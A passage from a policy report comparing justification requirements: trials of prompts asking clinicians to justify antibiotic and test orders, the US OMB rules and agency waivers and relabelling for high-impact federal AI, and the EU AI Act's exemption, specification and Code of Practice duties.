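This is reassuring, but it compares two years across all 28 clinicians, only half of whom had the justification prompt. For the remaining respiratory diagnoses, such as cough and pneumonia, clinicians with the prompt had somewhat higher odds of prescribing than those without it (odds ratio 1.29, interval 0.92 to 1.80). The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is also consistent with some relabelling.

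Doctors had little to gain from cheating, since typing a few words was about as quick as inventing a diagnosis. A false diagnosis also stays in the patient's record and may mislead the next doctor. In terms of the model, *e* + *rM* was probably greater than the effort of explaining. A hospital that faces months of work to justify its triage software has a much stronger reason to call it something else.

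### What doctors typed

Few of the reasons clinicians entered would satisfy an auditor. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* collected 560 of them from three later pilots in Chicago, which covered opioid painkillers, risky drug combinations in older people, and unnecessary tests. The average reason was 28.7 characters long. Some clinicians typed just "anxiety" or "discussed," and a common generic reason was that the benefits outweighed the risk. Others were more precise, such as the doctor who justified a prostate test for an elderly man by citing bone pain and an earlier high result that the patient had refused to follow up.

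Three physicians judged whether each reason supported the decision and rated 65% as uncertain, so most of the explanations would not persuade an outside reader on their own. The physicians saw only the contents of the box, whereas a colleague treating the patient could also read the rest of the notes.

Companies also write weak explanations, but the antibiotic trial shows why weak explanations alone don't prove that a rule is ineffective. Doctors who cancelled a prescription wrote no justification, so the recorded justifications could be boilerplate even if the prompt prevented half of the unnecessary prescriptions.

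When doctors keep giving the same sound reason, the clinic can also add it to the list of exceptions, so that the alert stops interrupting doctors who prescribe for that reason.

### Tests that older patients don't need

The research group later tried the method on other kinds of overuse. In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) randomised 60 practices with 371 clinicians. For 18 months, half the practices received alerts and a short course, and the other half received only the course.

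One alert appeared when a doctor ordered a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man aged 76 or older with no history of the disease. The alert began "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends," according to HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*. Doctors who went ahead had to give a reason, or the record would note that they hadn't.

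After adjustment for differences between practices, PSA testing hardly changed where doctors saw the alert, but rose by 8.2 tests per 100 men in the other practices. The alert led to an estimated 8.7 fewer tests per 100 men a year (7.1 to 10.2). This time a study without a control group would have missed nearly all of the benefit, because the alert mostly prevented a rise.

A second alert covered urine tests for women aged 65 or older with no specific symptoms. Among women who had a urine test, the share with no recorded reason for it fell by 5.5 percentage points more than in the control practices. A doctor could achieve that by ordering fewer tests or by writing down the symptom that prompted the test, and Persell and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate the two. Total testing with urinalysis fell by only about 1 per 100 women, so some of the improvement was real, but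 much of it may have come from better documentation.

The third alert warned against treating diabetes too aggressively and did not ask for a justification. It had the smallest effect, 1.4 fewer overtreated patients per 100. That fits the idea that having to give reasons matters, but diabetes treatment is also harder to change than a test order. The alert may also have led to some patients being undertreated. Among those whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, about one extra patient in 200 went on to develop very high levels. If a warning makes doctors treat less in general, a few patients will miss treatment they need.

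The two alerts that prompted doctors for reasons also described possible harms and what their colleagues do, so the trial can't show how much the request for reasons contributed. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Persell and colleagues cite a randomised trial of similar alerts that stated only the recommendations, without prompting for reasons, which found no significant reduction. They also cite a non-randomised study at a veterans' health system in Los Angeles, where a plain recommendation did reduce PSA testing.

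Researchers are also running trials on opioid prescribing. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, a randomised trial in patients with acute pain, found that comparing clinicians with their peers lowered the odds of an opioid prescription. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial in which clinicians are asked to justify an order only when the patient is at elevated risk and the order is risky, such as one for a high dose. Doctors learn to click past alerts that appear too often, so a narrow requirement to justify orders may work better than a broad one.

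### After the prompts stopped

The researchers switched off all three measures at the end of the antibiotic trial and went on counting prescriptions for a year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the results, which come from a separate statistical model and so start from slightly different rates:

| | When the measures stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|
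| Controls | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |

The gap between the justification practices and the controls shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6. After a year, only the peer-comparison practices still did significantly better than the controls. The researchers suggest that doctors quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, while the peer-comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves. Prescribing in the justification practices stayed below its original 23%, but the controls had improved almost as much, so little of that reduction can be attributed to the prompt.

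Results from the trial in older patients were more mixed after the alerts ended, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). A year later, PSA testing had risen again in the practices that had used the alerts, and the small effect on diabetes treatment had disappeared. Unexplained urine tests remained less frequent. Doctors may have learned to order fewer of them, or may just have got used to recording a symptom, which takes little effort.

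This kind of justification duty seems to work while it is in force, but people seem to learn little from it. Both research teams recommend keeping the measures in place, although the later team suggests showing the alerts less often.

### Why a text box might change a prescription

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the psychology, favours accountability that people expect before they form an opinion, to an audience whose views they don't know, as does the earlier experiment by Tetlock and colleagues. The review adds that the audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision.

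The antibiotic prompt meets only some of these conditions. The doctor's colleagues are well informed and have good reason to care about the patient's treatment. But the doctor can tell what they think, because the guideline is on the screen. The alert also appears after the doctor has ordered the drug, which ought to be too late under these conditions.

When clinicians first see the prompt, they have already decided to prescribe, but repetition may solve this timing problem. The trial's planners assumed that a full-time clinician would see about 15 patients a month with respiratory infections. At the initial prescribing rate, that clinician would see the prompt three or four times a month. By the second month, the clinician knows before entering the examination room that an antibiotic will require an explanation, so the requirement can influence the decision before it is made.

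A more serious limitation is that the doctors knew their audience, which encourages people to conform. The prompt probably worked more by making doctors follow the guideline than by making them think harder about each patient. That is fine for colds, where the guideline is nearly always right. In the pilot, a physician reviewed the records of patients who left without an antibiotic and came back with a bacterial infection, and found eight who might have benefited from an antibiotic. None of the eight died or had a prolonged hospital stay.

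Inconvenience could also explain part of the effect, since cancelling the order is the quickest way to dismiss the alert. The antibiotic trial had no arm in which doctors typed a reason that nobody else could see, so we don't know how much of the effect came from colleagues being able to see the reason and how much from the extra half-minute it took to give one.

### From prescriptions to purchases

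A doctor gains little from prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic beyond a satisfied patient and perhaps a shorter visit, so *B* in the model is tiny, and a few seconds of typing and a little embarrassment can outweigh it. A hospital might save hundreds of thousands of pounds by choosing triage software with weaker assurance. Having to write a justification won't outweigh that saving, so a duty meant to change the purchase would need a reviewer who could impose serious consequences.

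The hospital also buys software rarely. It might choose a triage system once every seven years, with different managers each time, so nobody gains the experience that taught doctors to anticipate the prompt. Fading of the effect matters less here, provided that the duty is still in force when the next contract comes up. The timing of the justification matters more, because if the hospital writes it after choosing a product, those managers may never make another purchase in which they can do better.

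The doctor who types the reason also made the decision, and can still cancel it with one click. When a hospital adopts software, a committee may make the choice, a lawyer may write the justification, and the chief executive may sign it. Each of them did only part of the job, so each feels less of the embarrassment that makes a doctor reconsider.

The largest difference is how much is known about the right answer. Decades of research support the advice not to treat a cold with antibiotics, and the trials excluded many of the patients for whom it might be wrong. With triage software, the better-assured product may not be the safer one. Pressure to conform would then do harm in some cases, and it could take years to find out which.

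The antibiotic trials resemble the daily use of the software more closely than its purchase, because a nurse must decide many times a shift whether to accept its ranking of patients. A prompt could change those decisions quickly, and a hospital could test it in a randomised trial. The hospital would have to choose the default carefully, though, because if nurses had to justify every departure from the ranking, many would accept it even when it was wrong.

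## United States federal agencies and high-impact AI

Since April 2025, US federal agencies have had to test an AI system and document how it might affect people before relying on it for an important decision. An agency that wants to skip these steps must justify doing so in writing. Because agencies deploy AI systems, many of them from outside companies, their record is an early test of what deployers do under such a rule, though it has no control group.

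The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced its Biden-era memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. The Trump administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but it kept most of the earlier memo's structure. Neither memo covers national security systems.

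### What agencies have to do

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, housing and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The classification depends on how the AI is used, so a chatbot that drafts newsletters isn't high-impact but could be if it assessed loan applications.

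OMB lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including controlling the movement of robots that could injure someone, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud. In health care, the list includes diagnosing patients, treating them and assessing their risk. A veterans' hospital that wanted to use AI to rank its emergency patients would therefore start from the presumption that this use is high-impact.

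Seven minimum practices apply to every high-impact use. Before deployment, the agency must test the system and write an impact assessment. It must also monitor the system for harm, train the staff who operate it, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision must be able to get a human review or appeal where appropriate, and users and the public must have a way to give feedback.

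The impact assessment sets out the system's purpose, its expected benefits, the quality of its data, its costs and its possible effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk. If the agency can't see a vendor's code or data, it can query the system and examine the answers. Many agencies will need to do this. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies reported this information.

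These practices require an agency to gather assurance about the system it has chosen, but not to consider whether a rival product has more. The assessment compares the AI with the agency's existing way of doing the job. An agency could follow all seven practices and still buy the less-assured of two products. Similarly, a European hospital can buy any certified device without explaining why it passed over a better-tested one.

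### Waivers and determinations

An agency that can't or won't follow the practices is supposed to stop using the system. It has two main ways to keep using it. It can waive one or more of the practices while accepting that the use is high-impact, or it can determine that a use on OMB's list isn't high-impact, in which case none of the seven practices applies. EU law lets some AI developers exempt themselves in a similar way.

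Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, a senior official who oversees its use of AI. The officer's role in determinations shrank between the two memos:

| | Waiver (both memos) | Determination in 2024 | Determination since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer, who can't delegate it | The Chief AI Officer, who can't delegate it | "An appropriate agency official" |
| What they must write | A risk assessment showing that the practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | A risk assessment showing that the use doesn't meet the definition | Documentation that the use doesn't meet the definition |
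| Who is told | OMB, within 30 days, with the justification and evidence | OMB, within 30 days, with the justification and evidence | The Chief AI Officer; OMB on request |
| Yearly recertification | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Public summary with reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The table of deadlines at the end of M-25-21 has agencies reporting determinations directly to OMB, which conflicts with the main text.)

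The two memos state the test for waivers in the same words, but the determination became easier. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI*, argues instead that the Trump administration made the test itself more permissive.

In the earlier model, a waiver is an open departure, with burden *c*, and a determination can be a scope exit, with burden *e*. The 2025 memo reduced *e* and left *c* unchanged. It probably also reduced *r*, the chance that someone catches a bad relabelling, because OMB no longer sees every determination automatically. A waiver takes more work than a determination, has to be renewed every year, and lifts only the practices it names, so an agency with a plausible case for either has little reason to ask for the waiver.

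OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to post a summary of each waiver, with its justification, by 3 April 2026. It gave no such instructions for determinations, and its list of inventory fields included none for explaining them, although the duty to publish reasons appears the same for both in the table.

Critics focused on waivers when OMB consulted on the first memo. According to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments, some people thought Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion to grant them. OMB responded by adding the yearly recertification and the public summaries. Others wanted agencies' budgets to depend on compliance, but OMB refused to commit to penalties in advance. M-25-21 sets no penalties either, and it creates no rights for the public.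 The only reviewers outside an agency are therefore OMB, which may or may not ask questions, and the journalists and campaigners who read the public entries.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices for their high-impact uses or stop using them. They also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, including planned, pilot and retired ones. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had 215 of those. According to the trade news site FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

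After the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on what 28 agencies had done. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. If those four systems did stop running, it was probably partly because of the deadline.

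The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the standards, but it didn't name any. Its new inventory contained only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. It is therefore unclear whether Labor stopped several risky systems or none.

Other agencies kept systems whose paperwork was unfinished. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its entry showed that monitoring was still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The one deployed high-impact use at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hadn't met all the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update. Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, although agencies had known about similar requirements since March 2024.

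Brookings reported in mid-April that more than 85% of deployed high-impact entries lacked some required information. That figure can't be based on the same count as the Veterans Affairs update. For 90 complete entries to be less than 15% of the total, there would have to be more than 600 deployed high-impact uses, but the whole inventory has only 445. Brookings probably counted before the department's update or used a stricter standard for completeness.

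The fields don't show whether Veterans Affairs carried out new tests that spring or recorded work it had done years earlier. Seven of the nine are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the system before deployment, and none covers the test results. A "yes" is evidence of compliance, but it doesn't show how often the software misses a tumour. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the department had published more about its protections for veterans in 2024.

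### Why there were almost no waivers

The only waiver that FedScoop described in its report on the deadline excused a document-search tool at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had labelled the tool not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) looked at 20 agencies' compliance plans. Most of the agencies described a process for granting waivers, but none reported approving one.

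The low number of waivers could be a good sign, since waivers are meant to be rare and an agency that follows all seven practices doesn't need one. The Veterans Affairs entries fit that explanation.

The 2024 memo let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, but M-25-21 does not. An agency that was still working on its safeguards after 3 April had to stop using the system or waive the missing practices. NASA and the EPA seem to have done neither, unless they granted waivers that they hadn't yet published. In their case, the absence of waivers suggests that missing the deadline had few consequences.

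The other reason for doubt is that agencies recorded 110 determinations, about one for every four high-impact uses, but hardly any waivers. This pattern would be expected if agencies preferred the easier route, since determinations are now less demanding than waivers. Some of the determinations may well be right. It would help to compare their number with the number made when determinations were as demanding as waivers, but the inventory had no separate category for them before 2025.

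### Systems that only changed label

High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 inventory, down from 16.5% for the two equivalent categories in 2024. Much of the fall is due to NASA rather than to mass relabelling. NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of them was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9%.

Brookings has a better measure, which matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it. Another eight gained it. So most of the matched uses flagged in 2024 kept their label after the change of administration. However, agencies had flagged 351 uses in 2024, which leaves about 140 that Brookings couldn't match. Some of those may have ended, and others may have continued under a new name.

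Around the deadline, the Department of Energy relabelled two deployed versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The EPA did the same with a records management system. None of these systems seems to have changed, but the new labels may be more accurate than the old ones. An office assistant seldom decides anything about a member of the public, so an appeals process for it would waste people's time.

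The Department of Health and Human Services' use of the high-impact label is harder to defend. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that the department gave the label to two of its nearly 450 listed AI uses, neither of which had been deployed yet. The department had flagged four uses in 2024, but none of them now has the label. The high-impact share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs.

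One of the four is a system from the software company Palantir that extracts information about parents separated from their children at the border. The department determined that the system was not high-impact because it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices." This explanation is more specific than most boilerplate, but staff use the system to identify families with missing information, so an error could delay the follow-up for a child.

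Another of the four helped staff work through a backlog of reports about the safety of children who had left the department's care. In the 2024 inventory, the AI was going to recommend which reports to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 describes it as extracting information and checking whether forms are complete, with no mention of priorities. The inventory doesn't show whether the department removed the ranking or only rewrote the description, which would be a scope exit. Removing the ranking would have made the system less risky and avoided the heavier duty, intentionally or not. American agencies sometimes change construction projects in a similar way to avoid a full environmental review.

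### A principal basis

More than half of the 32 downgrades in the Brookings comparison rested on the argument that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Brookings' Valerie Wirtschafter called the definition "extremely narrow." Friedler thinks the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. High-impact AI usually informs a person's decision, and it can be very hard to tell whether the person or the software was the main reason for it.

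Both memos use the phrase "a principal basis," which is not especially narrow when read literally, because a decision can have more than one. Under M-25-21, a use can also be high-impact even if a human oversees it. But the memo introduces its list of 15 presumed high-impact uses as covering AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An official who thinks the software is only advisory can therefore argue that the presumption never applied and that no written determination is necessary, even though another part of the memo requires one for any use in the listed categories.

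This may explain why some entries skip the determination. Health and Human Services, for example, plans to have AI do a first round of scoring on nursing scholarship essays. The inventory lists this use as not high-impact, with no sign that it was ever presumed to be high-impact. The number of sensitive uses that avoided the safeguards is therefore probably higher than 110.

Friedler would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would be easier to judge but would cover far more systems, including search tools that do little more than find files. During the consultation on the first memo in late 2023, some people already complained that the definitions covered innocuous uses. With more than 3,600 AI uses across the government, a broad rule would take staff away from the systems that could hurt someone, and staff might fill in every assessment with the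 same few paragraphs.

This is a good argument for a narrow definition, but it doesn't justify leaving the determinations unexplained. Writing a page on each of the 110 would take the government very little work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, complained to FedScoop that the public justifications at Health and Human Services were only two sentences long. That might be enough for Copilot, but for a system that handles the records of separated children, an outsider would want to know what staff do with its output and how often it is wrong.

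### Hiring tools

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave agencies its own interpretation of the high-impact test. Hiring is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) says that several common hiring uses generally are not. These include drafting job announcements, summarising applications and checking résumés against minimum qualifications. OPM thinks even software that scores and ranks candidates can fall outside the definition.

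OPM reasons that the AI isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion it supports. If officials in practice approve whatever the software recommends, OPM expects the agency to treat the use as high-impact, even if a human signs each decision. This would cover a nurse who has forty patients waiting and accepts every ranking on the screen.

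One of OPM's conditions is that the official would have reached the same result from the original documents, but nobody can verify this from a file. An official who reads a summary first may then find reasons in the résumé that agree with it. Liu and Li's experiments with Chinese judges suggest that people can write respectable reasons for a decision that had another cause. The condition also conflicts with the purpose of the tools, because officials save the most time when they don't read the résumés closely.

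OPM supplied model wording for determinations, including a tick-box for "not high-impact" and a space for a "concise explanation." Templates like this can produce boilerplate, but in this one OPM also asks for the specific facts of the agency's workflow, which some published entries lack. Anex-Ries told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that the guidance was generally a positive step, but worried that a tool could strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards.

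OPM thinks agencies had been making the opposite mistake. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes that agencies too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Hiring takes 87 days on average, but employees who try something new risk accusations of misuse, while the benefits of faster hiring go to others in the agency, so many do nothing. This sounds like reflexive compliance, though Starr gives no figures for how many agencies held back, and OPM has a hiring target to meet.

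### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI, including Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and check their identities against a database. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that the department appeared to make heavy use of determinations. The department then missed the April deadline and posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields but also changed the status of several systems.

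Customs and Border Protection reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact. It gave no reason and erased what it had written about the tool's safeguards. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," said Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology. The department did explain a second downgrade, of a visa database with facial recognition, saying that officers only use it to search for information.

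Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified its licence plate tool as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration, among other conditions. ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted the safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress." It may have cut the tool back to a small trial or changed only the label.

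Parts of the update were forthcoming. The Transportation Security Administration relabelled a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it said an appeals process was not applicable. ICE published a detailed entry for translation software used in immigration interviews. According to the entry, the software had been running since June 2025, about a year before the public inventory showed it in use.

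In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. This finding concerns disclosure. An agency could test a system properly without publishing anything about it, but the public would then have to take the testing on trust.

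The clearest changes in conduct at Homeland Security came when ICE retired two systems. ICE had used the first, Hurricane Score, since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. It had introduced the second, a résumé-screening tool, only in January 2026. Wirtschafter guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended, and ICE retired the résumé tool while under scrutiny for its rapid hiring. The memo may have hastened either decision, but OMB's inventory form has no question about why an agency retired a system.

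## The EU AI Act: exemptions and alternatives that must be justified

American agencies decide for themselves whether their uses of AI are high-impact. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly leaves that decision to the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market and usually its developer. A provider that thinks the strictest rules don't apply to its system must record why. Providers must also justify departing from official technical specifications, and companies with the most powerful models must show that they meet the Act if they don't follow a Code of Practice. The Commission has so far begun to enforce only the last of these three duties.

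### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

The Act lists areas in which AI counts as high-risk by default, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. The list, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems," so triage software that a company sells to hospitals is high-risk by default.

The official text of the exemption is in the European Commission's *Article 6*. A listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making." The provider can rely on any of four grounds:

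| Ground | Possible example in an emergency department |
|---|---|
| The system performs "a narrow procedural task" | Copying details from a scanned ambulance form into the right fields |
| It is meant to "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | Tidying the wording of a nurse's finished notes |
| It detects "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns," and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review | Flagging, at the end of the week, nurses whose rankings have drifted from their usual pattern |
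| It performs "a preparatory task to an assessment" | Translating a patient's old records before the nurse sees the patient |

These examples are invented, but the last two resemble ones in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

None of the grounds for exemption applies if the system "performs profiling of natural persons." EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their health. Software that ranks patients by predicted urgency would therefore probably be high-risk, however it was marketed. The profiling test depends on what the software does with people's data, whereas an American official can argue about whether software was a principal basis for a decision. Triage software that needs outside certification as a medical device is also high-risk by a separate route, to which the exemption doesn't apply.

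A provider that relies on the exemption "shall document its assessment before that system is placed on the market" and show it to national authorities if they ask. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, according to Springlex's *Article 49 Registration*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. Providers still have to register, and the preamble describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability." But the omnibus deleted one of the most useful items on the form, which Statewatch's *Annex II* gives as "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption. An outsider will be able to read the items that remain, listed in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, to learn what the system is for and which ground the provider relies on, but not why the provider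 thinks that ground applies. Even the two-sentence justifications that a campaigner criticised at the US health department are more than the EU form now has space for.

The deletion may also make the exemption harder to correct. The Commission must remove a ground for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that removing it is necessary to maintain protection, and a public collection of providers' reasons would have been an obvious place to look for such evidence.

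artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* sets out what happens when a provider gets the classification wrong. A national authority with "sufficient reason" to think an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it. If the authority is right, it orders the provider to bring the system into line by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent the application of requirements."

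A provider that made an honest mistake can therefore avoid a fine by complying once the authority finds out. That is fair, but in the earlier model it makes *M*, the loss from a failed relabelling, little more than the cost of complying late. A provider that is unsure whether it qualifies for the exemption thus has good reason to claim it and wait. The written assessment gives some protection against abuse because it records the provider's reasons at the time of sale, and an authority can compare them with the company's emails and advertising.

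The Commission has tried to block the simplest ways around the high-risk rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared in May, three months after the final version was due. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the draft requires providers to describe a system's purpose consistently in all their materials and doesn't let them avoid the high-risk label with a disclaimer or a narrow description. A company that called its software a scheduling aid in the contract and a triage tool in its sales presentation would fail the consistency requirement.

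### A head start for old designs

No provider has had to document an exemption yet, so there is no European counterpart to the 110 American determinations. In the omnibus, the European Union postponed the main high-risk duties, including Article 6, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas. For AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

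Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that lawfully sells its triage software to one hospital in November 2027 can sell the same design to a hundred more in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

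The grace period gives providers an incentive to leave a design unchanged. If a company rebuilds its model to miss fewer emergencies, and that counts as a significant change, the improved version has to meet every high-risk requirement, while the old one doesn't. Makers of medical devices faced a similar problem because they could have lost their old certificates by replacing the plasticiser DEHP. Software changes often, so many of these grace periods may be short, but providers still have a reason to put off larger improvements.

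### Departing from the official specification

Providers of high-risk systems will normally follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If those bodies refuse the request, deliver late or write inadequate standards, the Commission may write its own "common specifications". A provider that follows these specifications is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

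Under the fifth paragraph of *Article 41*, providers that don't follow the European Commission's common specifications "shall duly justify that they have adopted technical solutions that meet the requirements" of the Act "to a level at least equivalent thereto." This burden of justification applies to a provider's methods, not to anyone's choice between products. EU medical device law has a very similar clause.

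Suppose a specification required providers to test triage software on past records from five hospitals. One provider instead runs its software silently in two emergency departments for three months and compares its rankings with how the patients fared. The live trial may well provide better evidence, since old records can miss problems that appear in live use, but it is hard to say whether two live sites are "at least equivalent" to five sets of records. If the specification required a particular result, such as missing no more than two emergencies in every thousand patients, the provider could measure whether its software achieved it.

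In many cases, the provider will judge its own justification. According to the preamble to the omnibus, biometric systems are the only ones among the listed areas that may currently need a certifying body. A provider of triage software that wasn't a medical device would keep its justification on file in case a national authority asked for it. If the software were a device that needed outside certification, a certifying body would review it before sale.

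Nobody seems to have had to make this case yet. The omnibus gives the delay in common specifications as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

### Signing the Code of Practice, or not

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act singles out those that pose "systemic risk," meaning that their capabilities could significantly affect public health, safety or society as a whole. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

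The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to those broad duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter also places burdens of justification on companies. For example, outside evaluators should test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

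OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. A provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission." The European Commission's *General FAQ* offers providers the same choice. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models expect companies that don't sign to explain how their measures meet the Act, and suggest that they compare those measures with the Code's:

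| | Signatory | Non-signatory such as Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Those in the Code | Its own |
| What it has to show | That it keeps to the Code | How its measures meet the Act, for example by analysing the gaps between them and the Code |
| Questions from the Commission | Mainly about whether it keeps to the Code | Probably more of them, and more detailed |
| Presumption that it meets the Act | No | No |
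| If the Commission imposes a fine | Its commitments under the Code may count in its favour | No such credit |

If Meta makes the suggested comparison, it will have to study the Code about as closely as a signatory does, so the Code is in effect the default even for companies that reject it. But Meta gains more freedom over what it does to comply. "Adequate" sounds like a lower bar than Article 41's "at least equivalent". If Meta is right that parts of the Code go beyond the Act, it could do less than the Code requires in those areas and still comply with the law.

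Codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity," according to the preamble to the omnibus, whereas harmonised standards do. A company that signs the Code and follows it could therefore still have to defend its compliance with the Act.

Companies that claim an exemption or use an alternative must justify it to the Commission, which has more power than a shareholder and more technical staff than most judges. But the Commission has to keep trade secrets and other material it obtains under Article 55 confidential, so a hospital choosing software built on one of these companies' models can't expect to read the developer's justification.

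### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €150 billion could be fined up to €4.5 billion. In the model, *L* is now very large, but nobody yet knows *q*, the chance that the Commission rejects a weak explanation.

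On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If so, the office measures even non-signatories against the Code. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

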